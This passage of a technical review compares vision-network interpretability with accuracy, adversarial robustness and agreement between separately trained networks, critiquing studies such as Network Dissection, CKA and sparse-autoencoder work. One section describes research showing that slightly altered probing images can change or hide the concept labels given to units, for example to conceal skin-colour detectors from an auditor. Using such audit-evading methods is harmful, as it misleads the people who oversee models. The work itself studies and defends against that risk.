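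H is 1 for a four-pixel heatmap with values (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). When activation is concentrated, people can focus on a particular part of the picture instead of guessing what a large area has in common. Across six models, the correlation between H and agreement is 0.83, which is borderline significant (exact test, p ≈ 0.06).

Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable relation between how localised a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. The two findings can both be right, because people doing the forced-choice task never have to say where a unit is active, and a difference between whole models need not appear between the units of one model. Checking locality in convolutional networks would require the clicking task.

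DINOv3 is the most encouraging case because it shows that a highly capable model can also score fairly well on interpretability. It is among the most capable of the six models and, by its clicking and agreement scores, among the easiest foundation models to understand. Its training explicitly promotes local features, but one model isn't enough to establish that this is why it is easier to understand.

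### A definition that rises with accuracy

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, report the opposite of a trade-off. They tested ResNets, ConvNeXts and several vision transformers and found that more accurate representations were more interpretable, especially within one family of architectures. Their measure involves no human participants:

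1. They collect a library of concepts, such as 4,751 phrases that a language model lists for the ImageNet classes, or 200 groups of image patches.
2. They find a direction in the representation for each concept. For a phrase, they fit the direction to CLIP's estimates of how well the phrase matches each picture.
3. They replace the representation of a picture with its values along these directions, and set a share s of the values to zero, starting with the weakest.
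4. They train a linear classifier on the remaining values and divide its accuracy by that of a linear classifier on the original representation.

The interpretability score is the average of this ratio over different values of s:

score = ∫₀¹ (accuracy from concepts at s / original accuracy) ds

If the original accuracy is 80% and the classifier reaches 76% using a few concepts, the ratio is 0.95. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, this ratio and the original accuracy rise together for ResNets trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the score when Shen and colleagues removed the strongest concepts first instead of the weakest.

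| Network | Accuracy | Score | Score, strongest removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 0.695 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-34 | 64.2% | 0.719 | 0.298 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.766 | 0.340 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.1% | 0.776 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.0% | 0.780 | 0.354 |

Shen and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the relation doesn't depend on how they remove concepts. But in that column, the more accurate networks score higher even though the remaining concepts are the least relevant to the picture and explain it badly. This suggests that the score partly measures how well the classes remain separated after any loss of information.

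A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes whose activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that using concepts reduces the distance between the class averages by a fifth in every network.

| Original distance | Original accuracy | Accuracy from concepts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 0.985 |
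| 2 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.937 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 0.967 |

The ratio is higher at a distance of 4 than at 2 because well-separated classes can lose some separation without causing many errors. It is highest for the network that has learned almost nothing, since there is little accuracy to lose. Shen and colleagues also observed high scores at the start of training, when both accuracies were low. They say this doesn't affect the comparison of fully trained networks. That is reasonable for the early peak, but the effect of class separation remains.

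The content of the concepts may also matter less than the definition implies. ResNet-152's last layer has 2,048 units, fewer than the 4,751 phrases. If the phrases' directions span the layer, a classifier that uses all of their values can reproduce any linear classifier on the original activations, even if the phrases are meaningless. The measurement is then informative only when some values are removed. Repeating it with random directions would show how much of the score depends on the concepts.

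Rotating a layer's axes wouldn't change this score, because the concept directions would rotate too. In AlexNet, however, rotation removed most of the concept detectors. The positive relation concerns how well a few concept scores can replace a representation in a classifier, so it doesn't contradict the studies of single units or of people's answers.

Shen and colleagues also report that training for interpretability improves accuracy. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with an extra term that rewards accurate classification from a sparse set of learned directions, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.4%. But with shorter training, accuracy reached 77.1% when a tenth of the values were removed and 76.6% when none were. About two thirds of the gain from shorter training therefore appeared without sparsity, and may come from the extra training. The learned directions were also not tied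 to specific concepts, so they could represent anything.

### Choosing a pre-trained network

For the bird recogniser, the most useful accuracy figure comes from a linear classifier trained and tested on bird photographs, because it directly estimates what the frozen network can do. ImageNet accuracy is a rougher guide, and neither figure measures whether people can understand the units. If the network will be fine-tuned, the candidates should be compared afterwards. Any unit labels must also be redone, because nearly half changed in the AlexNet experiments.

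A count of concept detectors is useful if the explanations will refer to single units. For birds, the number of detectors for beaks, wings and other distinguishing features matters more than the total. Comparisons of counts are safest between layers of the same width. If the explanations will consist of example pictures, scores from people are a better guide. A score for the layer in use is more useful than a network average.

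Shen and colleagues' score suits someone who wants the classifier itself to work from named concepts. For that purpose, the accuracy at the number of concepts a person could read is a better measure than an average over all values of s. The loss of accuracy from using concepts can be small. On ImageNet, a large vision transformer classified 86.9% of pictures correctly from concepts, compared with 88.0% from its original representation.

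Because accuracy does not reliably predict any of these scores, it is sensible to shortlist networks that are accurate enough for the task and then measure their interpretability. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, for example, have similar ImageNet accuracy, but people scored about eight points higher at locating CLIP's features than at locating those of the other two.

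## Comparing interpretability with adversarial susceptibility

A network's adversarial susceptibility is the accuracy it loses when an attacker may change every picture by up to a fixed amount. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured it for three convolutional architectures on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could move a picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, moves each value by 3/√150,528 ≈ 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

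| Network | Unchanged pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 39.8% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 43.6% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.9% | 36.1% |

Adversarial training makes a network less susceptible. At each step, the program looks for the most harmful change δ to a training picture x within the limit ε, and adjusts the weights θ so that the network still gives the right label y:

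minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss. After this training, ResNet-50 lost 22 percentage points under attack instead of 76, but its accuracy on unchanged pictures was 18 points lower.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes adversarial susceptibility to the number of inputs. Tiny changes to many inputs add up, as they do in feature visualisations that look like noise. If a linear unit's 150,528 weights average 0.001 in size and an attacker changes every input by 0.004 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.004 ≈ 0.6. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.0016, so random noise can have almost no effect where an attack of the same size succeeds.

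However, a whole network isn't linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are much less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, and concludes that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Small input changes still add up in a single unit's weighted sum, but this can't fully explain how a deep network fails.

In the example, Network Dissection might correctly label the linear unit "dog" from ordinary photographs, but the label would not show that an invisible pattern can activate the unit just as well. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that object and part detectors in AlexNet and ResNet-18 respond strongly to adversarial pictures that don't contain the object or part. A 2019 paper with the same title counted detectors on Broden and found far fewer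 in ordinary networks when the pictures were adversarial. The units of adversarially trained networks kept their concepts more consistently.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

An attack could work by exploiting accidents of one network's weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that many attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the class. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that agreement:

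E[y · f(x)] > 0, but E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

Suppose a faint pattern gives the linear unit an average output of 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats. The pattern helps tell them apart, but an attacker who can shift the output by 0.6 can lower the dog average to the cat average. If the averages were 3 and −3, the same shift would still leave the two classes clearly separated.

To test whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

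1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose another class for it, such as "cat".
2. They changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the changed picture "cat" and added it to the new training set.
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unchanged pictures with their true labels.

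The new classes were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog becomes a cat. Restricted ImageNet sorts some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
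| Changed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because guessing gives 10% accuracy, while in Restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would give 58% unless the test set was balanced, since dogs make up 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes.

The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy but the strongest evidence. With random labels, the changes might add a little of the new class's visible appearance, and a later analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, visible appearance leads to the wrong answer, so a network that learned to call everything dog-shaped a cat would get every dog in the test set wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied largely on the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary pictures.

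They also tried the reverse, removing the faint patterns from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the two produced nearly the same activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Ordinary training on these adjusted pictures produced a network with good accuracy on both unchanged and attacked pictures. When they built the set using an ordinary network's activations, the resulting network was accurate on unchanged pictures but had almost no resistance to attack. Susceptibility therefore depends on what the training pictures contain as well as on the training method.

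Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This seems right for a complete explanation, since a list of visible concepts would leave out patterns that contribute to the answer, and annotators can't outline patterns they can't see. But the experiments don't show which units carry these patterns or how much each decision depends on them. A partial explanation could still be accurate about the visible features a network uses.

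### What adversarial training does to a representation

If adversarial training discourages the use of patterns that people can't see, the remaining features may be easier to understand. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They took two unrelated pictures and adjusted the first until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of the second:

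minimise over δ the distance ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where R(x) is the representation of picture x. In the ordinary network, the result still looked like the first picture even when its activations nearly matched those of the second. In the adversarially trained network, the result came to resemble the second picture. The match also required a much larger change than the attacks used in training, so the effect isn't limited to small disturbances. It also appeared for pictures of classes that were not in the training data.

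Engstrom and colleagues then synthesised pictures for single units by gradient ascent without a regulariser. The ordinary network's pictures mostly looked meaningless, but the adversarially trained network's pictures showed recognisable things such as stripes, and different starting pictures led to the same feature. This removes one reason to distrust synthesised pictures, since the search needed no assumption about what natural images look like.

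Rotating a layer's axes leaves all distances between representations unchanged, so the matching experiment can't show whether single units are the right parts to name. The synthesised pictures concern single units, but showing whether those units are special would require running the same search along random directions. The evidence is also mostly a selection of pictures, without scores from people.

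### Transfer despite lower ImageNet accuracy

Adversarially trained networks have lower ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that they should transfer worse. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, using 12 datasets and four versions of ResNet, each trained with several limits ε. They compared the best ordinary network with the best adversarially trained one, first with a linear classifier on the frozen network and then with fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy for half of the datasets.

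| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, adversarial | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Birdsnap | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| SUN397 | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

When the networks were frozen, the adversarially trained ones had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, though the difference was less than a quarter of a point on three of them. The average advantage was about five points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. Fine-tuning made the differences much smaller.

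The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that strong adversarial training removes fine details that some tasks need. CIFAR images have few fine details to lose, because enlarging them for an ImageNet network turns each pixel into a block of many. When Salman and colleagues first shrank the images in all the datasets to CIFAR's resolution, the best values of ε became much more similar, which supports this explanation.

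They propose that accuracy and resistance to attack each help transfer when the other is held fixed. Among networks of six architectures adversarially trained with ε = 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better to CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97, compared with 0.79 for ordinary training). The lower accuracy of an adversarially trained network therefore hurts transfer, but its greater resistance to attack can more than make up for this.

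### Concept detectors after adversarial training

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of networks, better transfer went with more object detectors, but that is not the case here. Chen and colleagues ran Network Dissection on their three pairs of networks. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the ordinary one, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units. The adversarially trained AlexNet also had more colour units and 28% fewer object units than its ordinary counterpart. Among its object units, 30 fewer were for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more were for sky.

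Adversarially trained networks nevertheless rely more on shape than ordinary ones do. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, the adversarially trained networks chose the shape about 67% of the time and the ordinary ones about 25%. They also switched off one unit at a time. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, units with texture labels mattered about equally for recognising shapes and textures, so a texture label is weak evidence of how the network uses a unit.

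The loss of object detectors seems to conflict with the recognisable pictures that Engstrom and colleagues synthesised, possibly because the two methods measure different things. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training usually made filters smoother, so they let less pixel noise through. Gradient ascent on such a network would produce cleaner pictures whether the unit responded to a dog or to a plain stripe. A clear synthesised picture shows that people can see the pattern a unit responds to, but that pattern need not be a nameable object.

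Chen and colleagues used ε = 3, far above the best value for transfer to most datasets, so their results don't show what happens to the units of the networks that transferred best, which were trained with a smaller ε. Running Network Dissection on those networks would be a useful comparison.

Few human interpretability scores exist for adversarially trained convolutional networks. Zimmermann and colleagues included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their forced-choice study, and people shown photographs scored about as well on it as on the other eight networks. Results from one network aren't enough to tell whether adversarial training generally makes units easier to understand.

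### Superposition as a cause of susceptibility

The superposition explanation attributes adversarial susceptibility to how a network stores features rather than to patterns in its data. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more susceptible as they stored more features, but left open how far this explains real adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the main cause.

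Their argument resembles the linear one, with features in place of pixels. If the attacker raises each feature i by a small amount δ_i, and its direction has an overlap c_i with the direction for "dog", the dog score changes by

Σ δ_i · c_i

Suppose 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker changes each by 0.05 with the matching sign. The dog score rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. With random signs, the typical change would be 0.05. A network can subtract a constant of, say, 0.2 to suppress ordinary interference, but not the attack. The false dog signal can then interfere with other features in the next layer.

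Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition is related to adversarial susceptibility in networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features occur. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of its length. Networks with more superposition were generally more susceptible, but susceptibility dipped where features share units in opposite pairs, an arrangement in which ReLU can block much of the interference.

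Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. Adversarial training avoids this because the features can occur equally often for both networks. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one. Some adversarially trained networks were also less susceptible than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

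Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time on networks trained on ImageNet with ε from 0 to 5. For the same number of directions, reconstruction was more accurate in the less susceptible networks. They infer that these networks have less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation.

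Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves units with simpler and less varied patterns. Simpler activations may be easier to reconstruct even if the overlap between features stays the same. For example, if a layer's activations varied along only eight perpendicular directions, an autoencoder with eight active directions could reconstruct them perfectly. It would need fewer directions because the layer had less to represent, not because its features interfered less.

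Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked pictures activated more of an autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a strong attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it by only 2%. Interference would produce such an increase, but the autoencoder may also need more directions to represent any activations unlike those it was trained on.

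Later work gives the account mixed support. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to interference. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which tested several kinds of network including ResNet-18, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. As networks gained capacity, the effect of this training shifted from reducing the number towards increasing it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that an attack formula based on overlap doesn't by itself show that superposition is the source of susceptibility.

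The superposition account must also explain why a network can learn from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. This is possible, but if the combinations were accidents of the first network's weights, they wouldn't help a new network classify unchanged pictures. So at least some of what the attacks add must be present in ordinary pictures of the new class.

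The two accounts can both be partly right. A network might learn faint but predictive patterns from its data and store them in overlapping directions. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Interference is a plausible explanation for these examples. To measure how much interference contributes to adversarial susceptibility, researchers would need to reduce superposition in a real network without changing what the network learns, and Gorton and Lewis say that no method for doing this exists.

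The accounts have different consequences for interpretability. If superposition is the main cause, reducing it should make networks less susceptible and easier to describe unit by unit, though they would store fewer features. Chen and colleagues' results fit this only weakly. At a very low IoU cut-off of 0.01, units in the adversarially trained AlexNet matched 22.4 concepts on average, compared with 26.1 in the ordinary one. If predictive patterns in the data are the main cause, separating the features would still leave some that people can't recognise.

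### Changing a unit's label without changing the network

Small changes to images can also alter the labels that researchers give to units. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) changed the probing images that Network Dissection or MILAN uses to describe a unit, without altering the networks. Random noise too faint to notice changed a small share of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, and a much larger share of MILAN's descriptions. In earlier layers, Network Dissection's labels hardly changed.

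Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. To change a unit's label from "bus" to "bed", for example, the program adjusts pictures so that the unit's activation falls where there are buses and rises where there are beds. This required altering fewer than 5% of Broden's pictures. In the higher layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, slight changes to less than a tenth of the pictures changed the label that Network Dissection gave to most units. Making a unit take a chosen label was harder and often failed. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than those for colours and textures.

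The random noise matters more for ordinary research, where nobody is trying to cheat. Reporting each unit's second-best concept and its IoU would show which labels could easily change. The deliberate changes matter when someone has a reason to cheat. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an auditor who uses images supplied by the company under audit to look for units that respond to skin colour. The company could hide such units by altering the images, without changing the network, and the auditor wouldn't notice the alterations by eye. An auditor can avoid this by collecting the images independently.

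## Comparing interpretability with agreement between separately trained networks

Names given to the units of a trained network may not apply after the network is retrained. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so with new random starting weights, the dog detector might be unit 200 instead of unit 12. If every unit has a counterpart in the retrained network, researchers can find it and reuse the name. Otherwise, the names describe only one network, and its features may depend as much on the starting weights as on the training images.

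### Matching units in four AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets on ImageNet from different random weights. The networks were about equally good, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues ran the validation pictures through all four and compared each unit i in one network with each unit j in the same layer of another:

r(i, j) = mean of (x_i − μ_i)(y_j − μ_j) / (σ_i · σ_j)

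Here x and y are the two units' activations at the same position, and μ and σ are a unit's mean and standard deviation. The correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a unit whose activations are twice as large as its counterpart's can still match it perfectly. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, gave similar results, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

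They paired the units in two ways. Best-match pairing matches each unit in the first network with the most highly correlated unit in the second, so several units can have the same match. One-to-one pairing uses every unit exactly once and maximizes the sum of the correlations.

Best-match and one-to-one pairing gave most units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner's correlation was often much lower. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network had six units for faces and the other had five. Best-match pairing could give all six a face unit as a partner, but one-to-one pairing would leave one of them with an unrelated unit, perhaps one for grass. Its correlation might then drop from 0.8 to 0.1, even though the second network represents faces just as well.

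In conv1, the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The best pairs responded to almost identical image patches, while the worst had little in common. The share of units with no match correlated above 0.5 rose from 17% in conv1 to 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3 and 92% in conv4, then fell to 75% in conv5.

### Predicting one unit from several

A unit without a partner may still correspond to a combination of units in the other network. Li and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a linear map to predict each unit in one network from all the units in the same layer of another. A penalty on the weights encouraged the map to use few units. The table gives the average prediction error.

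| Layer | No penalty | Penalty of 0.001 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a moderate penalty removed most of the weights but hardly raised the error. With penalties chosen to balance accuracy and sparsity, predicting each unit took an average of 4.7 units from the other network in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. Li and colleagues conclude that small groups of units span similar subspaces in different networks, but the individual units within a group differ. In the face example, both networks could distinguish the same faces but divided them among their units differently.

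This conclusion is well supported only for conv1 and conv2. The largest penalty probably leaves almost no weights, so a map that predicts nothing would have an error of about 0.5. In conv4 and conv5, the maps without a penalty did barely better than that. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The way the maps were trained may be part of the cause, because the conv5 map had a lower error with a moderate penalty than with none. The result is therefore least certain in the deeper layers, which matter most for interpretability because they contain most of the object detectors.

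### A strict test of shared subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested shared subspaces more formally. In their definition, a group of units X in one network matches a group Y in another if weighted sums of the units in Y can reproduce every unit in X to within a relative error ε, and the reverse also holds. For a unit with activation vector z, the condition is

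distance from z to the span of Y ≤ ε · |z|

To find the largest match in a layer, their program starts with all the units of both networks and removes any that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce. Each removal leaves fewer units for reproducing those in the other network, so the program repeats the check until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

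Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several VGG and ResNet architectures, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in most of those in deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, which they attribute to the small number of weights in early filters. Some layers near the output also scored higher, as they must for two accurate networks to give the same answers. Even there, most matches involved more than a handful of units.

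A score near zero is compatible with a good deal of partial agreement, so these scores need not contradict Li and colleagues' results. The two studies used very different standards. With ε = 0.3, a match has to account for 1 − 0.3² = 91% of a unit's squared length. If 0.5 is the error of predicting nothing, Li and colleagues' conv1 map left about a third of the variation unexplained, so a typical conv1 unit would pass only with ε above √0.34 ≈ 0.58. Removing one unit can also cause the units that depended on it to fail, and then the units that depended on those.

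It does rule out one simple explanation of why units fail to match, which is that one layer is just a rotated copy of the other. If that were so, every unit would lie exactly in the other network's span and the score would be 1. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is the wrong measure. They add that if the representations do differ, researchers need to rethink how to interpret networks.

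### Wider networks and untrained networks

Brown and colleagues found that agreement between networks stayed nearly constant as the networks were made wider. They were testing whether networks disagree because they have too few units, so that each has to leave out different features. They used ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, up to 32 times the usual width, paired units one-to-one, and averaged the agreement over all layers.

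In earlier work, researchers could average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy after reordering one network's units to fit the other's, which suggests that the units do correspond. But Brown and colleagues found that wider networks also tolerate averaging better without reordering, and even tolerate averaging with a network of random weights. Much of the improvement with width therefore comes from wider networks being more robust to disturbance.

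Brown and colleagues also compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones, and found that the untrained pairs agreed more at every width except the narrowest. They consider this evidence against convergence. Alternatively, random filters may respond mostly to simple properties such as brightness and colour, so that many of their responses rise and fall together. Training may replace these filters with more specific units, which can differ in more ways. Either way, a correlation between trained units is hard to interpret without the corresponding correlation for untrained networks of the same size.

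Agreement rises if the networks share their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to greatly increase agreement in later layers, both in ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. Someone who regularly retrains a network could therefore keep its early blocks, but would have to check that the names given to later units still apply.

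### Measures that ignore rotation

Many studies compare whole layers instead of pairing units. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines in its linear form as

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are matrices of the two networks' activations, with one row per picture, one column per unit, and each unit's average subtracted. XᵀY contains the covariance, up to a constant factor, of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating one representation doesn't change it, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains.

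Suppose two networks each have a dog unit and a wheel unit, which vary equally and are uncorrelated. The table shows how changing one of the networks affects the two measures.

| Change to one network | Average correlation of paired units | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate the axes by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 |
| Triple the wheel unit's activations | 1 | 0.78 |

With more units, a rotation has a far larger effect. If 256 uncorrelated units vary equally, a random rotation leaves each with a best-match correlation of about 0.18, while CKA is still 1. This is one way CKA can show agreement that unit matching misses. For example, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights,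 while several other common measures did not.

CKA also gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 10, and each has 100 other directions with variance 1 that the other layer lacks. CKA is then 10²/(10² + 100 × 1²) = 0.5, although the shared direction accounts for only 9% of the variance. Two layers can therefore have a fairly high CKA score even when their subspace matches are near zero.

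In the last row of the table, CKA falls even though the tripled wheel unit responds to the same things as before. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that rescaling or duplicating features changes ordinary CKA, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that two networks have different features. Canonical correlation analysis, another common measure, is unaffected by any reversible linear change and would give 1 in all three rows. That may be too permissive, since such a change can alter how a network behaves.

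Measures that are unaffected by rotation, such as CKA, cannot replace a test of interpretability. The conv5 layer of an AlexNet and a randomly rotated copy of it have a CKA of 1, even though the rotation removes most of the layer's concept detectors.

### Similar numbers of detectors

Network Dissection reports that retraining AlexNet from different random weights changed neither the total number of detectors nor the number of distinct concepts with a detector by much. It describes this as consistent with the findings on convergent learning.

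However, equal counts don't show that the same units recur. Two networks could each have detectors for 60 concepts and have only 30 of them in common. Comparing the lists of concepts would show how many they share, but two units with the same label can still respond to different things. If dogs cover 5% of the pixels, one unit could be active only on dogs' heads and another only on their legs. Both could reach an IoU of 0.10 for "dog", well above the cut-off, without being active in the same place.

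Many nameable units seem to have no close counterpart in a separately trained network. People could name about three quarters of the conv5 units in the Places205 AlexNet, but only a quarter of those in Li and colleagues' networks had a match with a correlation above 0.5. If both figures held for the same network, at least two thirds of its nameable units would lack such a match. But the networks were trained on different data, and the correlation includes weak activations that people never see when naming a unit. Two units might both respond most strongly to beds and still have a low correlation because their weaker responses differ.

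### Features shared by different models

Some studies look for shared features directly. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searches for units that occur in networks with different architectures and training tasks. It covers eight models, including three ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and three GANs. Because a GAN makes its own pictures, the researchers fed each GAN's pictures to the other models and compared the activation maps. The procedure has four steps:

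1. Enlarge the smaller of two maps to the size of the larger.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two units over all pictures and positions, whichever layers they come from.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Combine the pairs across models, and group units that respond to the same thing.

For a typical dataset, such as pictures of one ImageNet class, this left about 50 shared concepts. They included heads, hands and shirts, but also contours and shading, which no annotator had outlined. The shared units also have some use for editing pictures. Setting a unit's map to its minimum and searching for a new picture that fits the changed map could remove the matching thing, such as the beer from a glass.

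Fifty concepts is a small number relative to the more than 22,000 units in a ResNet-50, although a concept can involve several units and must appear in every model compared. The third step also sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be each other's closest match without being very similar. Correlated units may also respond to an object's usual surroundings. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, units in two models were active where the tongue would have been.

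Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, look for shared directions instead of shared units. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the last layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet. At each training step, the program picks one model i at random, turns its activations A_i into a short list of active entries, and uses the same list to rebuild the activations of all three:

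L = Σ over models j of ‖A_j − E_i(A_i) · D_j‖

E_i is the encoder for the chosen model, and D_j is the dictionary for model j. A dictionary entry for curves, for example, has a different direction in each model but should be active on the same pictures.

The shared entries ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. Entries common to all three models tended to be more important, while DINOv2 had some features of its own. The training loss rewards shared entries, so finding them isn't surprising. Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on one model at a time, and report that joint training found some shared features that the separate autoencoders missed. Those extra features need the most checking, since separate training provides no independent evidence for them.

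### Whether shared units are easier to understand

In 2015, Li and colleagues wondered whether units with several functions, such as one for wheels and faces, recur in other networks or arise by chance in training. Superposition is a reason to think such units may match poorly. Suppose a unit in one network responds equally to cats and cars, and its closest match in another responds equally to cats and grass. If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the units' correlation is only 0.5. If cats accounted for 90% of the variance in both units, the correlation would be 0.9. Units that respond mainly to one feature should therefore be easier to match across networks, as well as easier to name.

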